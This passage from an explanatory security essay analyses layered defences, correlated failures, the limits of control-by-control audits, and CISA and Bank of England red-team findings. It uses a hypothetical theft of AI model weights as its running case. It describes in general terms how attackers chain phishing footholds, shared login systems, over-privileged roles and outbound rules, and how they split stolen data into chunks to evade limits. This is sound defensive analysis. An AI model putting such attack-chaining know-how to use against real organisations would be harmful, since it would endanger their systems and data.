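Antivirus products are convenient for studying diversity because competing companies have already built many of them. *An experimental study of diversity with off-the-shelf antiVirus engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) examined whether combining products improves detection, using 1,599 samples of malicious software. According to *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues), decoy computers had collected the samples over 178 days, and the researchers ran them through 32 products. The results suggested significant gains from using more than one product. But all these products examine the same kind of evidence, so we can learn little from these studies about how an antivirus product works alongside a different kind of defense, such as a spam filter.

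*Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, by Boggs, Du and Stolfo, compares security products that examine different evidence. A drive-by download infects a computer when its user visits a malicious web page. The researchers took links from a feed of about a million spam emails a day and opened them on virtual machines running deliberately vulnerable software. When a machine became infected, they saved the email, the web addresses, the network traffic and the malicious program. They could then test each product on the evidence it examines from the same attack.

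In five and a half weeks, they recorded 1,463 infections from 730 emails, which they grouped by content into 36 clusters. Each cluster presumably came from one attacker. They tested more than 40 products and counted a cluster as detected only if the product caught every attack in it, since attackers can cheaply try again. These were some of the results:

| Defence | Clusters detected out of 36 |
|---|---|
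| Best antivirus product | 29 |
| Best domain reputation system, which checks for suspicious websites | 22 |
| Those two together | 33 |
| Network intrusion detector | 27, including 2 of the 3 that the pair missed |
| Spam filter | 31, including all 3 that the pair missed |

The antivirus product missed 7 clusters. If the reputation system had failed independently, it would have missed 14/36 of those, or about 2.7. It actually missed 3, so multiplying the two products' miss rates gives nearly the right answer for this pair. Across all pairs, misses overlapped slightly more than independence would predict, but for some pairs they overlapped less.

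Even a small overlap can matter a great deal. Boggs and colleagues imagine one product that detects 90 percent of attacks and another that detects 80 percent, with a correlation of 0.2 between them. They expect the pair to detect slightly less than 98 percent, the figure for independent products. The full calculation adds the covariance to the product of the two miss rates:

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 + 0.024 = 0.044

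The pair would therefore detect 95.6 percent of attacks rather than 98 percent, so the share that gets through more than doubles, from 2 percent to 4.4 percent.

The researchers also tested people by replacing the malicious links with harmless ones and sending ten emails from each cluster to randomly chosen users, 360 in all. Seventeen users clicked. The emails that fooled people were about as hard for the products to detect as the others, so the users' mistakes seemed largely unrelated to the products' failures.

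These results are encouraging, but they don't justify very small estimates of risk. The antivirus product, reputation system and spam filter together missed none of the 36 clusters, but if we treat the clusters as a random sample, this is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8 percent. The data are also old, dating from spring 2012 according to Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics*.

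A more serious limit is that the attackers sent the same kind of spam to every address they had. Boggs and colleagues expected spam filters and reputation systems to begin to fail against an attacker who targets a particular victim and uses a new web domain with no bad history. Such an attacker could get past both products with one carefully prepared attack, so the products' failures would no longer be nearly independent.

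Products also had trouble with new material. The average product detected 11.3 of the 36 clusters when first tested, and 27.3 after weeks of updates and repeated tests. An attacker who always uses new material could therefore face many products when their detection is weakest.

### What changes when the attacker can choose

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that probabilities can be used for deliberate attacks because they express the defender's uncertainty about who will attack, when and how, even if the numbers come partly from judgement. Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all, because attacks are deliberate. The attacker's intentions do change which probabilities apply. Littlewood and Strigini also accept that past data are almost no help in predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government.

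The averages in the formulas above depend on how often each kind of input or attack occurs. Attackers can change those frequencies by choosing which attacks to use, which makes attacks different from equipment failures such as a broken cooling pump. In the earlier example, three detectors each miss 55 percent of hard attacks, and 1.7 percent of attacks in the original mix get past all three. If an attacker knows which attacks are hard and uses only those, 0.55³, or about 17 percent, will get past the same three detectors, which is ten times the original rate.

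An attacker gains less from choosing the type of attack when the defences have opposite strengths. If two detectors both have detector A's strengths, an attacker who switches entirely to software exploits raises the chance of passing both from 1.64 to 3.24 percent. Against A and B together, the chance is 0.36 percent whether or not the attacker switches.

Attackers can also reuse what they learn. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, which help computers find a website's address from its name. The servers are in different places, so a fire at one hardly changes the chance that the others will fail. If an attacker had to guess a different, well-chosen password for each server, breaking into all 13 would take about 13 times the effort of breaking into one. But if all the servers ran software with the same hidden back door, an attacker who found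 it could enter every one.

Extra servers could even increase the risk if an attacker who controls one server can use it to corrupt the others. If each of the 13 servers independently has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12 percent. The same servers can therefore protect very well against fire but less well than a single server against this attack.

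An attacker may also keep the access gained at one layer while working on the next. Suppose each attempt on a layer succeeds 10 percent of the time and the attacker can keep trying. If every failure sent them back to the first layer, they would need an average of 1,000 runs to get through three layers. If they keep their access after each success, they need an average of 10 attempts per layer, or 30 in all. The 0.1 percent figure applies only if the attacker gets one attempt at each layer, and someone who can work quietly inside a network for weeks may get many.

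### Parts that layers often share

The most useful target for such an attacker is a part that several layers depend on. These are common examples:

| Shared part | How one failure can defeat several layers |
|---|---|
| Identity provider, the service that confirms who is logging in | Every system that trusts it accepts the attacker as a legitimate user. Microsoft's forged tokens worked this way. |
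| Administrators | One person may be able to change the firewall, the vault and the storage permissions. LastPass had a similar weakness in its senior engineers' vaults. |
| Endpoints, such as staff laptops | The attacker acts through a machine on which the user has already passed the checks, as on Ines's laptop. |
| Suppliers | The same flawed program or malicious update can run on every machine that was supposed to be a separate barrier. |
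| Logging | If all the layers send their alerts to one place, an attacker who disables it can work unseen in all of them. |

A diagram of an organisation's defences can hide these connections, for example by showing the vault, build servers and storage as three separate boxes when the same administrator can change all of them from the same laptop. Shared parts also have benefits. A single login system makes it easier to remove a departing employee's access everywhere, while a separate one for each layer would mean more systems to maintain and more chances to leave an old account open. A central log helps the security team connect events on different machines.

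The security team can look for a shared part by asking what each layer would still stop if the attacker already controlled the others. RAND uses a similar idea to define an independent security layer. If an attacker got through Fernhollow's first layer by taking over the login system, all three layers would fail this test.

### What layers achieve when they aren't independent

Even with the shared login system, Fernhollow's three layers let through 5 percent of attackers, compared with 10 percent for a single layer. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the second layer, which lowers the figure to 5.3 percent. Adding layers can't reduce the risk below the share of attackers who can exploit the shared weakness, but it still helps stop the others.

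Dumitraș (2014) observed a notable decrease in exploitation after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both introduced a sandbox, which confines malicious code so that an attacker who gets into the program can't easily take over the rest of the computer. Internet Explorer 7 also removed some old features that attackers could have used, so the sandbox may not explain the whole decrease.

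Layers are also more valuable if failed attempts can raise an alarm. Suppose, as before, that each attempt on a layer succeeds 10 percent of the time. Now suppose each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of alerting the security team, which removes the attacker for good. On each try, the attacker passes with a probability of 0.1 and is out with a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Otherwise they try again. Their chance of eventually passing the layer is

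0.1 / (0.1 + 0.18) ≈ 0.36

The chance of passing three such layers is about 4.6 percent, and the chance of passing six is about 0.2 percent. Without the alarms, a patient attacker would eventually pass any number of layers. The calculation assumes that the alarms keep working. An attacker who can first switch off a shared log removes the alarms' protection from every layer.

Designers can also remove the dependence itself. Suppose Fernhollow takes the storage layer off the shared login system and gives it separate accounts, administrators and devices. The new storage layer still misses 10 percent of attackers, but now fails independently of the other two. Together, those two let through 5.3 percent, so the share who pass all three is

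0.053 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

The risk falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, although no individual layer has become better at stopping attackers. Adding a fourth layer that trusted the old login system would have left the risk at 5 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish between keeping defences apart, making them different, and choosing differences to match known threats. Fernhollow's change mainly keeps them apart. Running different software on two servers is an example of the second approach, used in the hope that one flaw won't affect both. The third, which they call tailored diversity, aims to make each layer strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others, as with detectors A and B. It gives the designer the most control but requires knowing where each defence is weak.

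Diversity has drawbacks. Another detector brings more false alarms, and different software needs people who can maintain it. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 aircraft because keeping the teams apart would have limited communication between software and system engineers. That communication helps engineers catch mistakes in the requirements, which could affect every version of the software, however differently the teams wrote it.

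Multiplying miss rates is a reasonable approximation when defences examine different evidence and attackers haven't studied the target, as some of Boggs and colleagues' results suggest. It is badly misleading when the layers trust the same login system and an attacker has the time and skill to look for that shared part. Someone protecting an asset that attracts such attackers should assume they will find it unless there is good evidence otherwise.

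Even without evidence that layers fail independently, a defender can often claim more protection than the best single layer provides. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring defenses separately for each kind of attack. For any one kind, two defenses together can't miss more than the better of them misses alone, however closely their failures are related. Detector A misses 2 percent of phishing and detector B misses 2 percent of exploits, so the pair can't miss more than 2 percent of either. This limit is well above the 0.36 percent calculated earlier, but it holds even if every phishing attack that A misses also gets past B, and even if the attacker chooses which kind of attack to use.

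## Why do control-by-control audits miss these paths?

A control-by-control audit judges each control separately and then combines the verdicts. Fernhollow's auditor worked this way and made no mistakes, yet nothing in the file pointed to the path to the weights. Auditors can lose parts of a path when they set the scope, choose what to inspect, grade the faults they find, or accept a reason for not fixing one.

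### From a requirement to a verdict

An audit's scope is the set of systems, places and teams it covers. Within that scope, the auditor takes each requirement in turn, gathers evidence and decides whether the organisation meets it.

NIST sets out a detailed version of this procedure in Special Publication 800-53A, a guide to assessing the controls that US federal agencies use. It divides each control into determination statements, which are short claims for an assessor to check. In the 2014 edition, for example, a control on backups has seven statements. Six cover whether the organisation has decided how often to back up users' data, system data and documentation, and whether it keeps to that schedule. The seventh is that the organisation protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its backups in storage.

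An assessor can check a statement by examining policies, logs and other records, interviewing the people responsible, or testing whether something behaves as it should. The organisation decides how rigorous these checks are and how many items or people they cover. NIST (2022) has since replaced the 2014 edition. Assessors using the new edition judge each statement either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", according to a commercial summary, The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.3*.

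The seventh statement would have given an assessor at Fernhollow a good chance of finding part of the path, because a list of the roles that could read the weights backup would have included the build role. But the tests NIST suggests for this control cover how the organisation makes backups, not who can read them. An assessor could have read the backup policy, interviewed the team, confirmed that the bucket was closed to the public, and reasonably recorded the statement as satisfied.

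Auditors often inspect a sample because there is too much to inspect in full. Sampling works well for finding common faults, but it can miss an attack path, which may depend on one unusual bucket and one unusual role. Suppose Fernhollow has 200 storage buckets and the auditor picks 25 at random. If 20 of the buckets share a fault, the auditor has about a 94 percent chance of seeing it. If only one bucket holds a copy of the weights, the chance of picking that bucket is 12.5 percent. If the auditor also samples one in eight roles, the chance of picking both that bucket and the build role is about 1.6 percent.

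The payment-card standard lets assessors use samples when they look for card data stored in the wrong place. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) objected in *Compliance Cautions* that assessors could easily search every relevant system with automated tools, because card numbers have a well-known format.

Other audits differ mainly in who chooses the requirements. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm tests a service company's controls against general criteria for security and related subjects, and the company describes the system the audit covers. ISO 27001 certification covers how an organisation manages security. The organisation chooses the scope, assesses its own risks and decides which controls apply. Its risk assessment could describe an entire attack path, but only if somebody had already thought of that path. The payment-card standard, which had 851 separate controls in its 2016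 version, leaves organisations much less choice.

### Five entries in an audit file

Suppose Fernhollow had ordered two fuller and stricter audits shortly before the theft, one of the weights and one of everything else. The files could have contained all the entries below, and each would have seemed reasonable to the person who wrote it.

> Build service: outside the weights audit, because it handles only code.

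The auditor drew the boundary around the guarded store, but another team had already copied the weights outside it when making the backup. An audit scoped to where an asset should be will miss copies stored elsewhere, as well as any outside system that controls something inside the boundary.

Stevens and colleagues found this problem in the 2016 payment-card standard, which applied only to the part of a network that held card data. Target's certificate covered only that part of its network. An organisation could pass with no security controls on the rest of its network, although an attacker might enter through a neighbouring part and move from there to the card data. The researchers learned that a draft of version four would extend the standard to the whole network.

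Organisations also have an incentive to keep the audit's scope small, and some have rearranged their networks and teams to do so. This can improve security if it really isolates the important systems, but it can also leave weak systems connected to them and move those systems outside that scope.

> Build role: named approver on record, satisfied. Backups: weekly copies complete, satisfied.

Two assessors wrote the two halves of this entry after speaking to different teams. The theft depended on the role being able to read the backup, a fact that links the two halves. This division is normal, because NIST gives the owners of each system the main responsibility for assessing its controls. NIST also encourages organisations to share results between systems to reveal wider weaknesses. But here the assessors would have had to share the underlying facts, because two verdicts of "satisfied" don't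 show which role can read which bucket.

NIST also recommends using as many common controls as possible. These are safeguards that several systems share, so one assessment can cover them all. An assessor would approve Fernhollow's login system once, for example, and the vault, the build servers and the storage service would all inherit that approval. This saves money and makes the controls more consistent, but the file would show three protected systems without showing that one failure could open all of them.

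> Outbound rule names the provider, not Fernhollow's own account there. Low severity: the build servers hold only code.

The reason given here is true only if the build role can't read the weights. Suppose an attacker can already get into the build servers, and write L for the loss that a set of faults then makes possible. If the weights are worth 100 and nothing else counts,

L(role) = 0

L(outbound rule) = 0

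L(role and outbound rule) = 100

The first fault lets the attacker read the weights and the second lets them send data out, so stealing the weights takes both. An auditor who grades each fault as if it were the only one therefore gives both a zero. If the auditor instead asks how much Fernhollow would gain by repairing one fault while the other remains, the answer is 100 for either of them.

Stevens and colleagues graded problems by combining their probability with their severity, a common method. They rated the narrow scope of the payment-card standard as critical in severity but only a moderate risk overall, because an attacker would need a series of other security holes to exploit it. That was fair for a standard that applies to thousands of companies, but an auditor at one company can check whether the other holes exist. If they do, the attack's dependence on them doesn't make it less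 likely.

> Build jobs run without a second person's approval. Exception accepted for six months, because approval delays releases.

Organisations need exceptions, since a rule that suits most systems may stop others from working. But a manager who considers one exception tends to assume that the company follows all its other rules. If Fernhollow has ten open exceptions, its managers have approved each as if it were the only one, and nobody has approved all ten together.

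Exceptions can also last much longer than intended. Under Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules for protecting federal tax information, an organisation that doesn't comply can lose access to the data. But it can apply for a six-month waiver, and Stevens and colleagues found that the rules as written let it renew the waiver indefinitely.

> Laptops can open attachments from strangers, which is accepted because the vault protects the keys. The vault releases keys to laptops, which is accepted because every laptop requires a second factor.

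A compensating control is a safeguard that an auditor accepts in place of a missing one. Here the auditor accepts the vault and the laptops as compensating controls for each other. That would be justified if each could stop the attacker on its own, but neither could. Ines had already passed the second factor when she opened the attachment, and the vault trusted her laptop. The reasoning is circular, as it was with the copy of the build key that seemed to give an attacker a second way to get the key.

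Experts who reviewed the findings of Stevens and colleagues made similar arguments, though not circular ones. One said that leaking a company's internal network addresses was "inconsequential if boundary configuration is correct". The same expert thought that relying on antivirus software would matter little at an organisation that also protected its network segments, user accounts and main resources. Another gave problems in one electric-grid standard a lower probability because related standards strengthen the surrounding systems. These judgements may all be sound, but each assumes that some other control works. An auditor who accepts many of them needs to check that weaknesses in those other controls haven't been excused in the same way.

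### Why a longer checklist doesn't help

One remedy might be to inspect controls in combination. The set of controls that RAND published in 2026 for protecting model weights has 262 entries. The number of pairs is

262 × 261 / 2 = 34,191

and the number of triples is

262 × 261 × 260 / 6 = 2,963,220

The table shows how long an auditor would need at ten minutes per combination, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

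| Controls considered together | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 44 hours |
| 2 | 34,191 | 2.8 years |
| 3 | 2,963,220 | 247 years |
| 4 | 191,868,495 | 16,000 years |

Even checking controls in threes would not have been enough at Fernhollow, because the theft depended on four things: the vault's reader list, the build role, the location of the backup and the outbound rule.

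Adding controls to the list makes this worse. A 263rd control would add one item to inspect, along with 262 new pairs and 34,191 new triples. It could still be worth adding if it closed an important gap. But if it were a rule about paths, the auditor would have to trace those paths to check it.

Nearly all the combinations are irrelevant, because most sets of controls are unrelated to one another or to the weights. An auditor can avoid checking them by starting from the target and working backwards, as Baldwin's program Kuang did in the 1980s. The auditor asks where the copies of the weights are, which roles can read each copy, which machines can use those roles, and who can control those machines. At Fernhollow, these questions lead from the backup to the build role, the build servers, the key and finally Ines's laptop.

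Suppose each answer leads to three more machines, accounts or files, and the auditor goes back five steps. That makes

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 items

The auditor has fewer items to trace if some routes meet, because an item shared by several routes needs tracing only once. The work depends on the number of connections that lead to the weights, not on the number of possible combinations of controls.

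Searching for attack paths requires facts about who can reach what, and an audit file that records only whether each control passed doesn't contain them. Like any attack graph, the search also misses connections that nobody recorded and assets that nobody named as targets.

### Problems that survive perfect compliance

In 2020, Stevens and colleagues studied what could go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in digital security examined three US standards line by line, with at least three of them reading each standard. They looked for requirements that could leave an organisation insecure, and kept only the problems they all agreed on. They then asked four experts, who worked with the standards or had helped write them, to review some of the results.

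| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Reviewed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" means an expert had seen the problem or its consequences in practice. "Plausible" means the expert hadn't seen it but thought it could happen elsewhere. The two rejections for tax information came from officials in New York City, who said the city already did more than the standard required, for example by encrypting entire tax records. An organisation that did only what the standard required could still have those problems.

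The researchers deliberately gave the experts most of the high-risk problems, so the 73 percent confirmation rate may not apply to all 148. Results also varied greatly between standards, and the single expert for the electric grid confirmed only one of nine problems. The standards themselves date from 2014 and 2016.

The study is strong evidence that perfect compliance can leave an organisation insecure, but weaker evidence about attack paths. Of the 148 problems, 76 were processes that the standards didn't describe in enough detail, and 24 were ambiguous instructions. The payment-card standard, for example, set no deadline for fixing flaws found by a penetration test (a controlled attempt to break in). Better wording could fix many of these problems. The researchers also assessed each standard separately, so they couldn't count how often several small gaps would combine into an attack path.

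An assessor for the payment-card standard said that organisations often delay repairs, then assign one or two people to work on them full-time for the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. The auditor may therefore see the network in its best condition of the year. At Fernhollow, a team could have copied the weights to the wrong bucket a week after the auditor left.

*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of what organisations do about such gaps, based on usable answers from 40 security professionals in six sectors with an average of about 15 years' experience. Only 10 thought that compliance protected their organisations adequately from most threats, while 23 thought it didn't and 7 were unsure. Thirty-seven said their organisations had added measures beyond those they believed the standards required, most commonly multifactor login (32) and software that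 detects suspicious activity on machines such as staff computers (26).

Past incidents were the most common reason for adding measures, mentioned by 21 participants. Three said they were more likely to make improvements after a penetration test. One participant's organisation had searched for intruders, run live exercises and invited outsiders to report flaws, which uncovered "numerous gaps that scoped tests required annually did not find". This is a direct report of the problem with scope, but it comes from one person and doesn't describe the gaps.

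Extra measures can also go wrong. For 46 of the measures in the survey, participants said nobody had checked compatibility with the compliance standards. One organisation spent a six-figure sum on intrusion detectors and left them in storage. The participants were volunteers describing their own impressions, and Stevens and colleagues couldn't tell whether the standards were inadequate or the organisations had applied them badly. The survey also didn't cover attack paths, so it can't show how many of the gaps would have formed one.

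### How far the auditors' reply succeeds

Auditors can reply that checklists were never meant to find every path. A checklist makes assessors look at old accounts, backups and patches, including dull ones that a tester thinking like an attacker might skip. It lets assessors examine different organisations in the same way and compare the results, and NIST names consistency as a fundamental aim of its guide. It also sets a minimum standard, which many organisations still fail to reach. Inspecting one control at a time can expose plain faults like those at Capital One and Microsoft.

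A search for paths also depends on this groundwork. If Fernhollow had stopped patching, its attack graph would have gained many new routes, and cutting one or two would have achieved little.

NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), a draft of the current guide, states that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results", or paperwork for passing inspections. The final version's summary, reprinted in ComplexDiscovery's *Time to Assess?*, keeps this statement. But all four experts in the 2020 study had seen auditors use compliance documents as line-by-line checklists, and three auditors had assessed New York City's handling of tax information that way in 2018.

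According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-3.5*, the guide also has a section on whether a group of controls works together to provide what the organisation needs. In a report on automated assessment, NIST (2017) had already grouped controls into "capabilities", each meant to address a series of attack steps. This goes beyond judging controls one at a time. But the automated checks compare a system's actual state with its desired state, and at Fernhollow the two matched. The company had approved the build role, the reader list and the outbound rule exactly as the attacker found them, so a check against those approvals would have found no defect.

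The auditors' best evidence that standards cover attack paths is NIST's catalogue of controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. It includes risk assessment, penetration testing, red-team exercises and an option to combine the results of vulnerability scans to look for attacks that pass through several machines. An organisation that used all of these well would be checking for attack paths as part of following the standard.

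That answers a criticism of the catalogue, but not the criticism of adding up verdicts on individual controls. An organisation choosing controls from the catalogue may not choose these. Combining scan results wouldn't have helped Fernhollow either, because its attacker didn't exploit a software flaw.

A red-team exercise aimed at the weights could have found the path. But in a control-by-control audit, the exercise is just another control to check. If the requirement is to hold an exercise every year, an auditor can pass it whether or not the testers targeted the weights. Even a successful exercise can lose its value afterwards. If Fernhollow divided the testers' path into four faults, gave them to four teams and let each team grade its own, the team responsible for the outbound rule could rate it "low severity" again.

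The same choice arises in proposals for regulating AI companies. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), outlines three possible systems for checking these companies' security. The government would enforce the strictest one and run its own independent penetration tests. Of the other two, one would authorise companies to supply federal agencies and the other would certify them through an industry body. For both, the report lists incident reports, regular vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors, but no penetration tests. A company like Fernhollow might therefore win approval under either of these two systems before anyone had tried to reach its weights.

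## What do tests that attack the whole system find?

A red team could have tested Fernhollow by trying to steal from it. The testers would agree on a goal with a few managers, such as copying a harmless marked file stored beside the weights, and then look for any route to it that their rules allowed. They wouldn't check whether each control met its requirement. If they found the build key, they would use it to get into the build servers and keep looking for a route to the file from there.

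A vulnerability scan is much narrower. A program checks each machine for missing patches, unsafe settings and other known flaws, then lists what it finds. It can cover thousands of machines overnight, which no red team can do. But it doesn't use what it finds on one machine to get into the next, so at Fernhollow it might have found nothing.

Red teams sometimes skip the break-in. In an assumed-breach test, the organisation gives the testers a foothold, such as an ordinary employee's laptop, and they see how far they can get from there. This saves weeks of phishing, but it leaves part of the risk unmeasured:

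P(theft) = P(foothold) × P(theft | foothold)

The test measures only the last term, the chance of theft once an attacker has a foothold. Suppose testers who start from Ines's laptop reach the weights in 8 attempts out of 10. If 10 percent of attackers can get such a foothold, about 8 percent of all attackers will succeed. Fernhollow could lower that 8 percent by making its staff harder to phish, but the assumed-breach test result would stay at 80 percent.

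### Three tests by the US government

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs red-team tests of federal agencies and of organisations that provide essential services. It publishes some of the results without naming the organisation. The team usually starts by trying to reach sensitive systems, which the organisation has chosen as targets, without being detected. It then deliberately acts more conspicuously to see whether anyone responds. A few trusted employees know about the test and can tell the security team whether a suspicious event is part of it.

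CISA has reported tests of a large organisation with sites across the United States (CISA, 2023), an infrastructure operator (*Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, 2024), and a federal agency, where the test was unannounced (CISA advisory, 2024). In all three tests, the team took over the Windows domain, the set of accounts and computers that one central system manages, and could then log in to most of those computers as almost anyone.

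| | Multi-site organisation | Federal agency | Infrastructure operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of test | Three months in 2022 | About eight months in 2023, three of them working openly with the defenders | About three months |
| Foothold | Phishing | An unpatched web server and, separately, phishing | A back door left over from earlier security testing |
| Weaknesses the team joined | Ordinary accounts with administrator rights; a server that stored other users' login tickets | A former employee's password file on an open shared drive; passwords unchanged for over eight years; administrators of different ranks using the same servers | A web account with excessive rights; a shared store of unprotected keys; poor separation between networks |
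| Furthest point | Workstations connected to both target systems | A machine at a partner organisation | Several sensitive systems |
| What stopped the team | A multifactor prompt at one target, lack of time at the other | Nothing inside the agency's Windows network | No route found to the network that runs physical equipment |
| Time unseen | The whole quiet phase | Five months, until CISA told the security team | Until CISA reported the flaw it had used to get in |

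The multi-site organisation did several things that auditors check well. It ran regular penetration tests and fixed what they found. The red team examined more than three million of its internet addresses without finding an easy way in, and couldn't crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts (accounts that programs use) it tried. The team had to resort to phishing emails, and two of the seven recipients fell for them.

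The team could read the organisation's directory of accounts from a phished workstation. The directory showed that several ordinary users had administrator rights on one server, so the team phished those users and gained access through one of them. The server stored login tickets for everyone who had logged in to it, much like the machines in Heat-ray's identity snowball. The team used the server to take over the domain.

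The organisation required staff to change their passwords every 60 days. The team recorded one user changing only the last character. The password for the account that signs login tickets at one site had not changed for more than a decade. An auditor could have approved the 60-day rule without learning anything about this much more powerful account.

One of the team's plans closely resembled the last step at Fernhollow. The organisation trusted a range of internet addresses because its own cloud systems used them. The team rented an address in the same range from the same cloud provider, and a workstation inside the network connected to the provider's systems. The team planned to use this connection to reach one of its two targets, but the quiet phase ended first. The federal agency had a similar weakness, since most of its machines could connect to broad ranges of addresses at Amazon's cloud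 service.

The multifactor prompt on the other target stopped the team, but the quiet phase ended before they could try to get around it. The prompt therefore delayed them, but we don't know whether it would have stopped an attacker with another three months.

### Small weaknesses across boundaries

At the federal agency, the team used the unpatched web server to reach a group of servers running the Solaris operating system. In an old backup there, it found a privileged account's scrambled password, which it quickly cracked. That account opened many of the servers. To get into the rest, the team captured the password of the account the agency used for its own vulnerability scans. The scanner needed wide access to inspect every server, so even a strict review of its privileges might have approved that access.

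The team still couldn't get from the Solaris servers into the Windows network because it had no valid login there. It got in separately by phishing an employee, then found the old password file and took over the domain. After that, it used the agency's connections to other federal organisations:

federal agency → first partner → second partner

At the first partner, the team cracked the password of an account that had too few privileges to be useful there. But the first partner had a trust relationship with the second, so the team could use the account to look for weak accounts at the second partner. It found one with high privileges and used it to take over a machine.

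An assessor at the first partner could reasonably have called that account low risk, because the harm was possible only at another organisation. CISA says regular assessments and audits rarely identify or test such paths, because of who owns the networks, what the legal agreements allow and how little suppliers disclose. Gong and Qian's merger example had the same problem with indirect access, but a single corporation could at least compare all the lists.

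The agency's staff and software picked up signs of this first phase, although CISA calls it undetected. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network traffic, but the security team didn't know they were doing so. Security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the first phishing program, but the staff's daily routine didn't always include reading its alerts. The defenders also left one type of outgoing traffic unmonitored because they believed the agency's parent organisation was monitoring it.

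The multi-site organisation did notice some of the test. CISA carried out 13 noisy actions there and recorded a reaction to three. The defenders isolated a machine that was collecting information about accounts, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported a simulated ransomware attack. Nobody reacted when the team sent out a gigabyte of mock sensitive data.

### The back door that earlier testing left behind

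Phishing failed at the infrastructure operator. The team emailed 13 people, and one of them ran two malicious programs, but a security product blocked both. The product also raised an alert, but nobody read it. The operator had two such products on its workstations. The team had identified one from public information, but the other blocked the programs, and the team didn't learn about that one until later. This is good evidence for using different defences, especially ones that an attacker can't study in advance.

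The team then found a way in that the operator could have closed earlier. According to CISA, the operator's security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers accepted the risk. Later, the operator invited outsiders to report flaws, and one of them exploited the software to get in and left a back door. The managers then approved a web firewall as a compensating control, but the staff set it only to monitor traffic, not to block attacks. The back door probably stayed on the server until CISA's team found it.

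An auditor who only asked whether the operator had a web firewall would have missed this fault. Sending the firewall some hostile traffic would have exposed it, without any need to trace an attack path. The red team showed what the fault could lead to. From that server, the testers reached a shared store holding the files of hundreds of users and took 61 private keys. They controlled several other servers within a week and the Windows domain in about two weeks.

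Once CISA officially reported the flaw, the defenders began searching for intruders. They cut the testers back to four machines and forced them to spend time rebuilding access. Eventually, the testers and the operator's trusted employees agreed that the defenders would only watch, so that the test could continue. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the defenders could hunt for an intruder than of whether they would have started without the warning.

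The team also tried to send a gigabyte of mock data out of this network. The first attempt failed, probably because of a limit on transfer size. The team then succeeded by sending the data in blocks of 100 megabytes. The defenders cut off the machine a few hours later, after the data had left. But a terabyte of model weights would take 10,000 such blocks, so the same response might interrupt the theft of a large model if the thief sent the data slowly enough.

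### Two defenders against nearly the same attack

CISA published a comparison of two tests on 25 August 2026. According to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), CISA tested a government services provider and a water utility at the same time, using nearly identical methods, and eventually gained full control of both domains. SC Media's *CISA red team finds critical infrastructure vulnerabilities* reports that the weaknesses included default passwords and faults in the service that issues digital certificates.

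The two organisations differed mainly in how they responded. The water utility's security team isolated the affected machines within minutes. eWeek reports in *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* that this stopped the original intrusion, so CISA continued with an assumed breach. The other organisation's security team received alerts but did little to stop the attack. Paganini (2026) writes in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that this organisation never detected the breach. Both accounts can be true if nobody recognised the alerts as signs of an intrusion.

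"Full domain compromise" therefore describes two different results. At the utility, a real attacker would have had to start again after losing the first foothold. The assumed breach showed that a foothold the security team missed would give an attacker a path to the whole domain. The utility still needed to close that path, but its fast response made the path much harder to use.

In the four advisories, CISA's team took over the domain at all five organisations. These aren't a random sample, because some of the organisations asked for a test and CISA doesn't choose at random which tests to publish. Even in a random sample, five successes out of five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 55 percent (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). But one of the five had a strong perimeter and a history of regular testing, so it is hard to dismiss them all as obviously careless.

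### Tests of banks

Financial regulators use threat-led penetration tests, in which specialists first research who might attack a particular firm and how, and testers then imitate those attackers. The UK's scheme, CBEST, tests live corporate systems. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) combines findings from 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and firms that run financial markets. The testers imitated hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders, among others.

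The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is a single move, such as stealing a password, so this figure doesn't tell us how many tests reached their goal. The weaknesses cover every part of an attack chain:

| Part of the chain | Weaknesses that testers exploited |
|---|---|
| Foothold | Staff who fell for phishing; help desks that barely checked who was contacting them; unpatched systems |
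| Credentials | Weak passwords; passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders |
| Lateral movement | Accounts with excessive privileges; poor separation between networks, including between development and live systems |
| Egress path | Monitoring that missed stolen data leaving or mistook malicious traffic for legitimate traffic |

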